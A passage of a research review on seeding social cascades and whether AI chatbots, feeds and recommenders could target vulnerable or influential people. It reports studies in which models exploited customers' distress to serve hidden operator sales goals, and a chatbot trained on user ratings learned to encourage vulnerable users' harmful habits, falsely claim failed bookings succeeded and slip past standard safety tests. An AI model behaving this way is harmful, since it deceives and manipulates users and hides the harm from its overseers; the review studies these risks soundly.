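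This trial had no villages with random seeds, so it cannot show that central farmers were better seeds than randomly chosen ones. The advisers' choices were a demanding comparison, because advisers could consider things that a network map leaves out, such as a farmer's motivation. The results are compatible with Akbarpour and colleagues' theorem on random seeding, which applies only when one exposure can be enough. In Malawi, farmers who knew both seed farmers were more likely to learn about pit planting and adopt it than similarly placed farmers who knew only one.

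### Asking villagers who spreads news well

A planner can also ask people who would be good at spreading news. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2019), in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, tested this in two Indian states. The news was about a chance to get a free mobile phone or money in 213 villages in Karnataka, and about monthly immunisation camps in 521 villages in Haryana. In both trials it travelled further from the people villagers had suggested than from random seeds.

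This is the most direct support for targeting over random choice, and it comes from many more villages than the other trials. But the size of the advantage is uncertain. Chin and colleagues note that the confidence intervals for the main comparisons with random seeding span orders of magnitude. A single conversation is also enough to pass on news of a free phone, so the result may not carry over to habits or convictions.

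### Peer leaders chosen by an algorithm

*Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention* (Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, 2020) reports the trial closest to the computer science in the earlier sections. The researchers enrolled 713 young homeless people at three drop-in centres in a large US city. They trained about 15% of the participants at the centres as peer leaders, who then had three months to talk to others about HIV testing and condoms.

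Wilder's team had earlier designed the ARISEN method for this setting, but it required too many interviews in sequence, with people who were often hard to find. The algorithm in the trial instead used interviews with about 20% of the participants, who were chosen by picking people at random and then a random friend of each. It then searched for a set of leaders that would do well whatever the activation probability was, allowing for only about half of those invited coming to the training.

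Each centre hosted three groups at different times. One group had leaders chosen by the algorithm, one had the people with the most friends as leaders, and one had no leaders. With the algorithm's leaders, the odds of anal sex without a condom fell by 31% relative to the group without leaders. With the most popular leaders, the estimated fall was 20%, which was not statistically significant. For vaginal sex without a condom, neither result was significant at the 5% level.

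Wilder and colleagues treat this as evidence that the algorithm works better than choosing the most popular people. But the two estimates are close, and their margins of error overlap heavily. The trial had only nine groups, none with randomly chosen leaders, and 42% of participants missed the three-month survey. The results also combine the leaders with everyone else, so they do not show how much the young people without training changed.

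*Pilot Testing an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm That Selects Homeless Youth Peer Leaders* (Rice, Petering and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier pilot with 11 peer leaders among 62 homeless young people. The share who had recently had an HIV test rose from 58% to 76% over three months, while condom use did not change significantly.

A more recent trial in Uganda, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Game Changers, a Social Network Intervention*, did look at the contacts separately. It trained people with HIV to promote prevention among those they knew. The training reduced participants' own sense of stigma and led them to speak up more, but it had no direct effect on their contacts' prevention behaviour. A later analysis found more testing and condom use among the contacts participants had talked to. But participants chose whom to talk to and may have picked people who were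 already receptive, so this comparison has the same weakness as a comparison between friends.

### Does targeting beat random choice?

Five of these trials included communities with random seeds, and in all five some form of targeting did better than random seeding on at least one measure. Chin and colleagues question how strong that evidence is. In the first Honduras trial, the margin of error for vitamins (an increase of 7–18%) relied on treating people in the same village as largely independent, although seeding works through their influence on one another. Eight villages had random seeds for one product and nominated friends for the other, and in three of them the random seeds happened to be better connected, which made the comparison less clear.

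Chin and colleagues also found a way to test nomination using trials in which all the seeds were chosen at random. Some random draws pick people whom nomination would probably have picked too. If a village's seeds were three times as likely under nomination as under random choice, that village gets a weight of three in the estimate for nomination. A village gets a weight of zero if nomination could never have picked its seeds.

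They applied this to 150 Chinese villages where researchers had promoted crop insurance to about 23% of households in intensive sessions. Nomination would have lowered take-up by an estimated 4.4 percentage points, from an average of 45%. In 28 New Jersey middle schools, where about 7% of students had been seeds in a campaign against bullying and other conflict, nomination would have added an estimated 0.10 reported conflicts per student, compared with an average of 0.15.

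These results don't support the idea that nominated friends are reliably better seeds, but neither shows that nomination does harm. The Chinese estimate is only as informative as data from about 28 villages would be, and both results fell just short of the usual standard of significance in the most cautious tests. Chin and colleagues suggest that the surveys may have covered the wrong relationships, or that well-connected people may be harder to persuade. Popularity may still have mattered in the schools, because conflict fell more where a larger share of the seeds came from the most popular tenth of students.

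### Cascades that nobody planned

Researchers start cascades on purpose in field trials, but online platforms record millions that nobody planned. In *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (2012), Goel, Watts and Goldstein examined seven online settings, including games, communication services and Twitter. The vast majority of cascades were small and stopped within one step of the person who started them. Even the largest cascades often consisted mostly of adopters directly linked to one of a few dominant people.

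*The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) later analysed a billion cascades on Twitter and found that popular posts spread in many different ways. Their popularity depended mostly on the size of the largest single broadcast, such as a share by an account with a huge following, and long chains from person to person were uncommon. One would expect roughly this pattern with a reproduction number below 1 in a network where a few accounts have enormous audiences.

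Large cascades are also hard to predict. *Everyone's an Influencer* (Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues, 2011) tracked 74 million cascades of links posted by 1.6 million Twitter users. The largest tended to start with people who had many followers and had been influential before, but most posts by such people did not spread widely. Predictions for a particular person or link were unreliable. *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) reports that even with detailed data on users, content and past success, the best models explained less than half of the variation in cascade size.

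These studies may even overstate influence. Bakshy and colleagues counted a user as influenced if they posted a link after someone they followed had posted it, although both might have found it on the same news site. The studies may also miss some influence, because some people may change their minds without sharing anything. The data come from a period when Twitter mostly showed people posts from accounts they followed, so cascades may look different on a feed that recommends posts from strangers.

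Bakshy and colleagues concluded that the reliable way to use word of mouth is to target many people and depend on the average result. Under a wide range of assumptions about costs, the most cost-effective seeds were users with average or below-average influence.

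## Would an AI system single out a few users, and which ones?

In most of the trials above, researchers looked for seeds whom other people would follow. A company or an AI system might instead single out people because they are easy to influence. By the formula from the first section, targeting one person changes d × (1 + m) people on average, where d is the direct effect on that person and m is the seed multiplier. Targeting by vulnerability means picking people with a high d, and targeting by network position means picking people with a high m.

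Suppose a lonely user trusts a chatbot, and its advice raises their probability of adopting by 20 percentage points (d = 0.20), but they influence almost nobody (m = 0.1). A youth club leader is harder to persuade (d = 0.02), but brings in ten others on adopting (m = 10). Targeting either one adds 0.22 adopters on average, including the user targeted. A system that gains only from the response of the person it is talking to would still score the lonely user ten times higher, and nearly all of the resulting change would be in that user.

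The operator, the company that deploys the system, can direct the targeting, or it can emerge from training without anyone asking for it.

| | People who are easy to move | People whom others follow |
|---|---|---|
| An operator directs it | A shop tells its chatbot to press anxious customers | A film studio pays a platform to pick reviewers who affect many other users |
| Training produces it | A chatbot learns which users reward harmful encouragement | A feed learns which users get their friends to respond |

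### When an operator sets a hidden goal

A company that puts an assistant on its website writes instructions for it that customers never see. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what 15 language models do when those instructions include a sales goal.

1. They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options, such as taking a $150 voucher or a $420 refund from an airline. They recorded which option each model recommended without a goal, and kept only the cases where it had a clear preference.
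2. They then told the model to get the customer to take the other option.
3. The customer's message mentioned either a vulnerability, such as being very short of money, or its opposite.
4. Two other language models judged whether each reply pushed the operator's option, and whether it used the customer's situation to do so.

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's option, and 12 of them exploited distress or money worries to do it. Across the nine open-source models, the goal made replies exploit the customer's situation more often. This increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers with money worries than for those without, and 6.7 points larger for customers in distress than for those who were not. Having nobody to talk to made no difference. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol, did not significantly target either distress or money worries, so the behaviour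 is avoidable.

The basic instruction told the model only which option to sell. It did not ask the model to look for weaknesses, so the model came up with the targeting itself, though it was still pursuing a goal the operator had set. But the customers were synthetic, and the study measured what the assistants wrote, not whether real customers would have followed the advice.

### When training on user feedback produces the targeting

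A model can learn to single out users even without a sales goal if training rewards it for pleasing users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

1. A language model wrote about 130,000 opening situations, many of them with a description of the user.
2. The chatbot, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, replied. Another language model played the user and rated the reply from 1 to 10.
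3. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as having received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as having received a thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the former and fewer like the latter.
4. They repeated the process with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

They used four settings, and the chatbot learned harmful behaviour in each of them:

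- In therapy conversations, users wanted approval for habits such as gambling or drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool always failed. The chatbot learned to claim that it had worked, or to talk users out of the trip.
- When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view.

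In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only a minority of users, described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, reward such replies. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Encouraging everyone's harmful habits would have lowered its ratings from the other 98%, so it could earn the most reward by telling the two groups apart.

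The chatbot could also learn to target vulnerable users from a cue unrelated to weakness. In a follow-up, half the users were vulnerable, and their descriptions differed from the others' only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and it did so faster than when the descriptions mentioned gullibility. In another version, both groups started with identical messages, so the chatbot could only tell them apart as they talked. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and, by mistake, in 20% of those with the others.

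The chatbot selected users by their vulnerability, not their network position. The simulated users had no contacts they could influence, and the reward depended only on the user's own ratings, so targeting influential people would not have increased it. But the result with colours suggests that a model could learn to use any visible trait that predicts reward, which might include a large following if the reward depended on it.

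### Mitigations, and the limits of simulated users

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing standard safety data into the training had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to steer users away from booking instead.

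The study's main weakness is that it used a language model in place of real users. The descriptions often stated the vulnerable users' traits outright, whereas real users reveal them only in part. Some of the incentives were also artificial. In the advice setting, for example, users who took the harmful action had a good experience and then gave better ratings, which the researchers call unrealistic. They argue that the concern holds if a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies. This reasonably defends the claim that targeting can emerge, but it doesn't establish how often it would in a deployed product. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 27 billion parameters.

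### Why standard tests could miss it

A chatbot that mistreats only 2% of users can look normal in tests that never imitate those users. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different answer. The other checks whether it praises a poem or argument more when the user likes it. The toxicity test has the model complete unfinished sentences. None of the three tests includes a dependent user who wants permission to gamble.

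Even models trained on entirely vulnerable users often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, any difference disappeared. The added safety data improved some scores without reducing the harm in the therapy setting, so a developer who relied on the scores could conclude that the problem was solved.

Newer tests measure manipulation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in the US, the UK and India that record how often a model uses manipulative techniques and whether participants change their beliefs or behaviour. But an average over all participants can hide harm to a few. A model that manipulates 2% of users every time and nobody else has an overall rate of only 2%, so a test also has to compare how the model treats different kinds of users.

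### Users who shape other people's recommendations

Network position can matter even on a service where nobody has friends or followers. With collaborative filtering, the method behind the film recommendations that Domingos and Richardson studied, one user's ratings can change what strangers see. In *RecMax* (2012), Goyal and Lakshmanan posed a seeding problem in which a company gives a new product to k users, the seeds, hoping that their high ratings will lead the system to recommend it to as many other people as possible. They suggested that a platform could choose the seeds for its clients as a service.

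A simulation of this used music ratings from 10,000 Yahoo users and a recommender that bases its suggestions on the ratings of similar users. With 500 seed users, the number of others who would receive the recommendation depended heavily on who the seeds were.

| How the 500 seeds were chosen | Others who would see the recommendation |
|---|---|
| Highest average ratings | 5,073 |
| Most similar to other users overall | 4,628 |
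| At random | 3,719 |
| Most ratings given | 132 |
| Lowest average ratings | 2 |

The most active users, an obvious choice for a marketer, were among the worst seeds. Recommendations also rose sharply once there were enough seeds, because the system recommended the product to someone only after at least five similar users had rated it. In film ratings from 6,040 users, seeding the 50 users with the highest average ratings produced 288 recommendations, while seeding the top 250 produced 3,656. Going from 700 seeds to 1,000 slightly reduced the total. The assumption of diminishing returns therefore fails here, as it does in complex contagion. Goyal and Lakshmanan proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can come within any reasonable factor of the best seed set in every case.

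These 500 seeds were 5% of the Yahoo users, which is more than a few. The simulations also assumed that every seed would like the product, and they counted recommendations, which people can ignore.

Eskandanian, Sonboli and Mobasher (2019), in *Power of the Few*, measured how much influence users have without any campaign. They removed one user at a time from the data and checked how much everyone else's top ten recommendations changed. Most users had little effect and a few had a large one. In a sample of 1,527 users of a job site, the 50 most influential together changed 40% of the recommendations for about 55% of users.

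Which users were influential depended on the algorithm. When the recommender looked for similar users, the influential ones tended to have typical tastes. With matrix factorisation, which summarises everybody's ratings as a small number of underlying tastes, they tended to be far from the average. An operator could therefore create or remove influential users by changing the algorithm, perhaps without noticing. Removing a user shows only that other people's recommendations change, not that they shift towards anything that user wants.

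### What objective would favour influential users?

Facebook's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021) gives an example in which the feed ranks a friend's running video highly because the user often interacts with that friend's posts. A system that counts only the viewer's engagement like this gains nothing when a user persuades someone else. It would favour influential users only if its objective gave it credit for what their contacts do later.

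Suppose a feed scores each post by the viewer's expected engagement plus the engagement expected from the viewer's followers if the viewer shares it. Post A gets 1 point for the viewer's own engagement, and the viewer will never share it. Post B gets 0.8 points, and the viewer has a 1% chance of sharing it, which would add 0.02 points per follower. For a viewer with 50 followers, B scores 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.02 × 50 = 0.81, so A ranks first. For a viewer with 5,000 followers, B scores 1.8 and ranks first. The system therefore shows well-connected people the posts they are more likely to share, even though nobody instructed it to find such people.

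Facebook seems to have used something similar. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, by Metz for CNN, reports that from late 2017 Facebook ranked posts by "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a measure that gave different point values to responses such as likes and comments. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that Facebook's researchers blamed the heavy weight on reshared material for making angry voices louder. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal note, mentions a ranking model called "Downstream Share MSI". The company had already removed the model's value from the ranking of civic and health posts, and planned to test removing it for all posts in countries at risk of violence. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists the note among the documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen shared and Gizmodo later published.

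The name suggests a prediction of the interactions that follow when a viewer shares a post, but the note does not define it. It is therefore unclear from the note whether the model accounted for how many people each viewer could reach.

The clearest published case is LinkedIn's feed. *Feedback Shaping* (Tu, Lo and colleagues, 2019) describes a deployed system that chose posts partly for their effect on the people who had written them. Likes and comments encourage people to post again, so the engineers estimated how much one more response would raise each author's probability of posting in the following week. They added this estimate to the score of the author's posts in other people's feeds, which rewarded the system for changing one user's behaviour through other users' reactions.

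That objective favours authors who respond most to encouragement. If one more like would raise a newcomer's probability of posting from 4% to 6%, while a celebrity would post anyway, the newcomer gets the boost. The model could use an author's number of connections to predict the response, but the objective gave credit for posting at all, however many people the post would reach. It therefore came closer to selecting people who are easy to move than influential ones. LinkedIn has since rebuilt its feed around large language models, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn rebuilds its feed from scratch with LLMs and GPU powered ranking* (2026), so this part may no longer be in use.

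For assistants, there is no comparable public evidence of an objective that counts what users' contacts do.

### From "it would pay" to "it will happen"

A system won't necessarily learn to target influential users, even if doing so would raise its reward. Feed platforms have the data needed for such targeting, and some have used objectives that count effects on people other than the viewer. But the system would also have to learn which users bring in the extra reward, and singling them out would have to work better than treating everyone alike.

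The most influential users are difficult to identify because the reward arrives late and through other people. Suppose a user has 100 contacts, each with an independent 10% chance of clicking on a certain kind of post in a given week. Together they will make about 10 clicks, give or take 3. If influencing the user raises their probability of adopting by five percentage points, and each adopter leads to 0.3 extra clicks, the average gain is 0.015 clicks. Distinguishing that gain from chance would take about 320,000 users who were influenced and as many who were not. A large platform has enough users to detect such an average, but it would need far more data to learn which users have the most effect.

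Current training methods may also struggle with delayed rewards. When Williams and colleagues trained their chatbot over conversations of up to ten steps, the training was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than training over one or two steps. They expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. LinkedIn's engineers avoided the problem by building a separate model to estimate the effect on each author, so people designed how indirect influence was credited.

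Singling people out may not benefit the system either. A seeding campaign has a budget, while a feed already reaches all its users and can show a shareable post to everyone with little extra effort. Selecting users helps when the same treatment would work against the system's objective with most people, as harmful encouragement did with 98% of the simulated users. Posts aimed at influential users might do so if, shown to everyone, they drew complaints or displaced something more engaging.

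The missing evidence is therefore on whether a system whose reward favours influential users learns to find and target them. In published work, no one appears to have trained a recommender or assistant on the responses of users' contacts and then checked whom it targeted. Researchers could do this by extending the simulation by Williams and colleagues. They would give the simulated users friends, include the friends' responses in the reward, and vary each user's vulnerability and number of friends separately.

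An operator who wants to seed a population could skip this learning, rank users by number of followers, and instruct the system to promote something to those at the top. Most of the models that Jiang and colleagues tested pursued a hidden goal when the operator gave them one, though none of the instructions concerned well-connected users.

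## How strongly do recommenders and assistants change the people they reach?

A cascade can start only if the system changes the influential users it targets. This direct effect is d in the first section's formula. In several recent experiments, one conversation with a chatbot trying to persuade people changed what between a tenth and a third of them said or did. A chatbot that slipped its arguments into everyday use for eight weeks changed about 1% of people. Changes to social media feeds have had small or undetectable effects.

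### From a shift in attitude to an adoption

In the models from earlier sections, a person has either adopted or not. Most persuasion experiments instead measure how far people agree with a statement and report the average shift. An average rise of 10 points on a 0-to-100 scale could mean that everybody moved by 10 points, or that one person in ten went from 0 to 100 while nobody else moved. Only the second case resembles ten percentage points of adoption, because somebody who goes from strongly to mildly opposing a policy hasn't adopted anything.

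Researchers often give the shift in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. If the answers follow a bell curve and everyone above the original average counts as a supporter, moving everybody up by 0.1 standard deviations turns about 4% of the population into supporters. The same shift converts only about 0.6% if supporters must be at least two standard deviations above that average, because adopting is difficult or unpopular.

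### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the closest test of what a company could do by secretly instructing its assistant.

1. They built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial assistant, recruited registered voters in three US states, and gave them four weeks to get used to it.
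2. They randomly assigned 3,160 participants. For 1,422 of them, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It was to do so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally. The other 1,738 used the same chatbot without the instruction.
3. For eight weeks, they paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week on subjects of their own choice.
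4. They then surveyed the participants about basic income, and 81% responded. Afterwards, about 510 of the respondents who had used the ordinary chatbot, chosen at random, had one conversation with a chatbot that overtly argued against their view, while the rest chatted about something unrelated. Everyone then answered the questions again.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes towards the chatbot's side by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069). The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412).

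Velez and colleagues also turned one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, into a yes-or-no vote. The covert chatbot gained 1 percentage point on that measure (interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the overt conversation gained 21 (16.9 to 24.9). These figures are the closest to d. The interval for the covert chatbot includes both no effect and an effect large enough to decide a close referendum.

The comparison somewhat favours the overt conversation, because participants answered immediately after it, whereas the last covert mention could have been weeks old. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for a covert mention in the final 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, still less than a third of the overt one. The researchers cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later, so nobody knows how much of the 21 points would have lasted.

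### Why the covert arguments achieved so little

Velez and colleagues expected basic income to come up for nearly everyone, but after five weeks it had come up for only a third of the people in the covert group. They then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to every participant's home screen. Even so, 40% of the covert group went the whole eight weeks without a mention of basic income, and the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations.

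A chatbot would have even fewer natural chances to bring up most political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. Users would soon notice if a chatbot raised such a subject when they asked for a recipe.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the result. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that increase gives an effect of about 0.068 standard deviations on those who heard the argument because of the instruction, less than a fifth of the overt effect. Participants whose earlier chats suggested many openings heard more than twice as many covert arguments as those with few, but their views shifted no more. The covert arguments were also brief. Sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words per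 covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one.

A company could tell its chatbot to argue harder, but some users noticed the persuasion even in this restrained version. The covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and more intent on persuading them, and said they were less inclined to keep using it, although they had used it just as much during the study. Perceived bias can also make a chatbot less persuasive, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

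Covert persuasion could be stronger than this experiment found, because Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade. But they also paid people to chat and chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views. Both choices should have made persuasion easier than it would be in an election.

### What one open conversation can do

The overt result fits a series of survey experiments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these, collected 76,977 responses from British adults who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. In its final experiment, the leading models of the time moved people by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. A month after people talked with one of them, GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

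In the same study, giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average. Such information may therefore help a system choose whom to approach, but it seems to add little once the conversation starts. Training for persuasion added more. When a second model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, a small model that anyone can download went from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. An outside group could therefore build a highly persuasive system without access to a leading company's best model.

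*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the most persuasive configuration in these experiments moved people by an estimated 16 points, and by 26 points if they had disagreed at the start. It compares this with an experiment by Lin and colleagues on the 2024 US presidential election, where conversations with a chatbot moved support for a candidate by only 2–3 points. People had presumably already heard most of the arguments about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. In the same research, conversations about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs produced shifts of 10 points or more.

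People can agree with a statement without acting on it, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the petition, not from people whose minds had changed. Attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported it, and the chatbot versions that shifted attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. A chatbot can therefore produce an adoption, in the models' sense, by getting a sympathetic person to act. This may matter for a cascade, because friends can respond to what a person does or says but not to a private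 opinion.

All these figures assume that the conversation takes place. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the experiment on candidates knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and the participants who signed petitions were being paid for their attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that AI persuasion costs $48–74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting voters into the conversation, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is too small to transform campaigning. Skill is no longer the main obstacle. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI argues better than human experts in text conversations, and its comparison group of elite debaters included four world champions.

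### Products that a chatbot is paid to promote

An assistant has little difficulty finding an opening to persuade shoppers, because they ask it for a recommendation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people who regularly read e-books choose one to keep from a large catalogue. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Afterwards, they asked participants whether anything had seemed biased and, if so, which products the system had favoured. The last column gives the average share of a participant's answers that were right, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

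| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

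The chatbot's words had a large effect, while position alone had little. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent cut its advantage over the neutral chatbot by about 60%, from 34 percentage points to 14. In the basic income experiment, the covert effect was about 90% smaller than the overt one. The two settings differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests that persuasion can still work when its intent is hidden. The covert shopping chatbot had a relevant conversation with every shopper as they were deciding, and the shoppers had no earlier opinion about most of the books.

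The choices also mattered little to participants. When Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead of their book, between 61% and 70% took the dollar, with no significant difference between the groups. In the groups that had faced persuasion, learning about the sponsorship afterwards lowered the share who kept their book by only about 5 percentage points. The chatbot therefore redirected a weak preference, and the people it persuaded wanted their book no less than others wanted theirs. Nothing suggests that it made people enthusiastic enough to push the book on their friends.

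### What changes to a feed do

A feed can show a user a post at every visit, but in experiments feeds have had much smaller effects than persuasive conversations.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in Science in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rerank the feeds of 1,256 X users in the US. For seven days, the extension either moved posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or antidemocratic attitudes far down the feed, or added more of them. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Three-quarters of participants said the extension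 had not affected their experience of the site, perhaps because the reranked feed contained only real posts by other people.

Longer exposure did not produce a larger effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. Some rankings promoted constructive posts, and others inserted news or posts that might appeal to both parties. Together they reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations, and narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees on a feeling thermometer. The rankings ran through a browser extension that worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the ordinary feeds.

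*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the ranking that X itself was using in the summer of 2023, whereas researchers designed the rankings in the two studies above. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 US users to the algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of the accounts they followed, for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policies and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (interval 0.04 to 0.21). The share who called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable rose by 5.5 percentage points (0.8 to 10.2). Which party people supported and how they felt about the two parties did not measurably change.

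Switching the algorithm off did not produce the opposite effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm had led people who switched to it to follow more conservative activists, and people who switch it off keep the accounts they already follow. But participants had chosen their original feed, so the two groups may also have differed in ways the researchers could not observe.

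This asymmetry may help explain the results of earlier experiments that Meta and academic researchers ran on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In one, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues showed 23,377 users about a third fewer posts from politically like-minded sources for three months (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). None of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably. Another experiment replaced the algorithmic feeds with chronological ones (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). People spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change, according to Gauthier and colleagues.

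The older results are also consistent with small effects. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only shifts of 0.12 standard deviations or more, over four times the effect Stray and colleagues later found.

### Advice and habits

There is less evidence on habits. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter such as their health with GPT-4o, 75% followed its advice. Some of them would have done the same thing anyway, so this figure doesn't measure how much the advice changed their behaviour. It does show that an assistant's influence is seldom limited by people failing to act on advice they asked for.

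In *Tailored to you* (2026), people took up slightly more of a chatbot's advice from session to session as they became familiar with it. Participants whose chatbot was personalised, either by remembering them or by having their survey answers, took up less advice in the first session than those with an ordinary chatbot.

Changes in whom people follow may be the most durable effect in these studies, because a followed account keeps sending new posts, while an opinion formed in one conversation fades over the following month. Switching to X's algorithm raised the share of users who followed at least one conservative account by 3.7 percentage points. It also raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds, which they would see without the algorithm, by 9 percentage points.

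### What these effects would mean for a seeding campaign

The table applies the measured effects to the first section's example, in which a system targets 1,000 people to move 1% of a city of a million. The last column gives the seed multiplier the system would need. For books, the comparison is with the neutral chatbot.

| Treatment | Outcome | Extra people changed per 1,000 targeted | Multiplier needed |
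|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument (Velez and colleagues) | Sides with the chatbot on basic income | 10 | 999 |
| Seven weeks of X's algorithm (Gauthier and colleagues) | Calls the Trump investigations unacceptable | 55 | 181 |
| One persuasive conversation (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Signs a petition | 128–197 | 50–77 |
| Covert sales chat (Salvi and colleagues) | Chooses a sponsored book | 138 | 71 |
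| One overt conversation (Velez and colleagues) | Sides with the chatbot on basic income | 210 | 47 |
| Open sales chat (Salvi and colleagues) | Chooses a sponsored book | 344 | 28 |

The outcomes differ too much to rank strictly, and we learn more about a person from a signed petition than from their choice of a free book. But every multiplier in the last column is far above the highest estimate from the Mumbai salt trial, about 1.6. Even a system that converted all 1,000 of its targets would need a multiplier of 9, so better persuasion alone would not let 1,000 people shift the city's population.

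Weak covert persuasion is better suited to reaching everyone than to targeting a few seeds. If everybody in the city used the assistant and the covert effect really was 1 percentage point, it would change 10,000 people without any word of mouth. An operator who relied on a few seeds would need the much larger effects of an open conversation, and would have to get those particular people to have one.

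### Nobody measured the participants' contacts

None of these experiments tested whether participants' friends, relatives or followers changed. Velez and colleagues surveyed only the people who used their chatbot. Gauthier and colleagues recorded which accounts their participants followed, which shows links in the network but not the opinions of the people behind those accounts.

Piccardi and colleagues came closest to measuring whether effects spread between users, because they recorded how often participants reposted what they saw, which is how an online cascade continues. The repost rate was 1.07% among people who saw more hostile posts, compared with 0.52% in their control group. Among people who saw fewer, it was 0.46%, compared with 0.74% in their control group. Neither difference was statistically significant, and testing how the reposts affected their readers would need far larger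 samples.

The multiplier for changes caused by an AI system is therefore unknown. Using a multiplier from the field trials is risky, because the seeds in those trials received months of home visits or were given coupons to hand out. Someone whose view of basic income has moved by a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale may never mention it. But a friend who repeats a chatbot's argument might persuade people who would have distrusted the chatbot. People may also talk to a chatbot instead of a friend, which would change the network.

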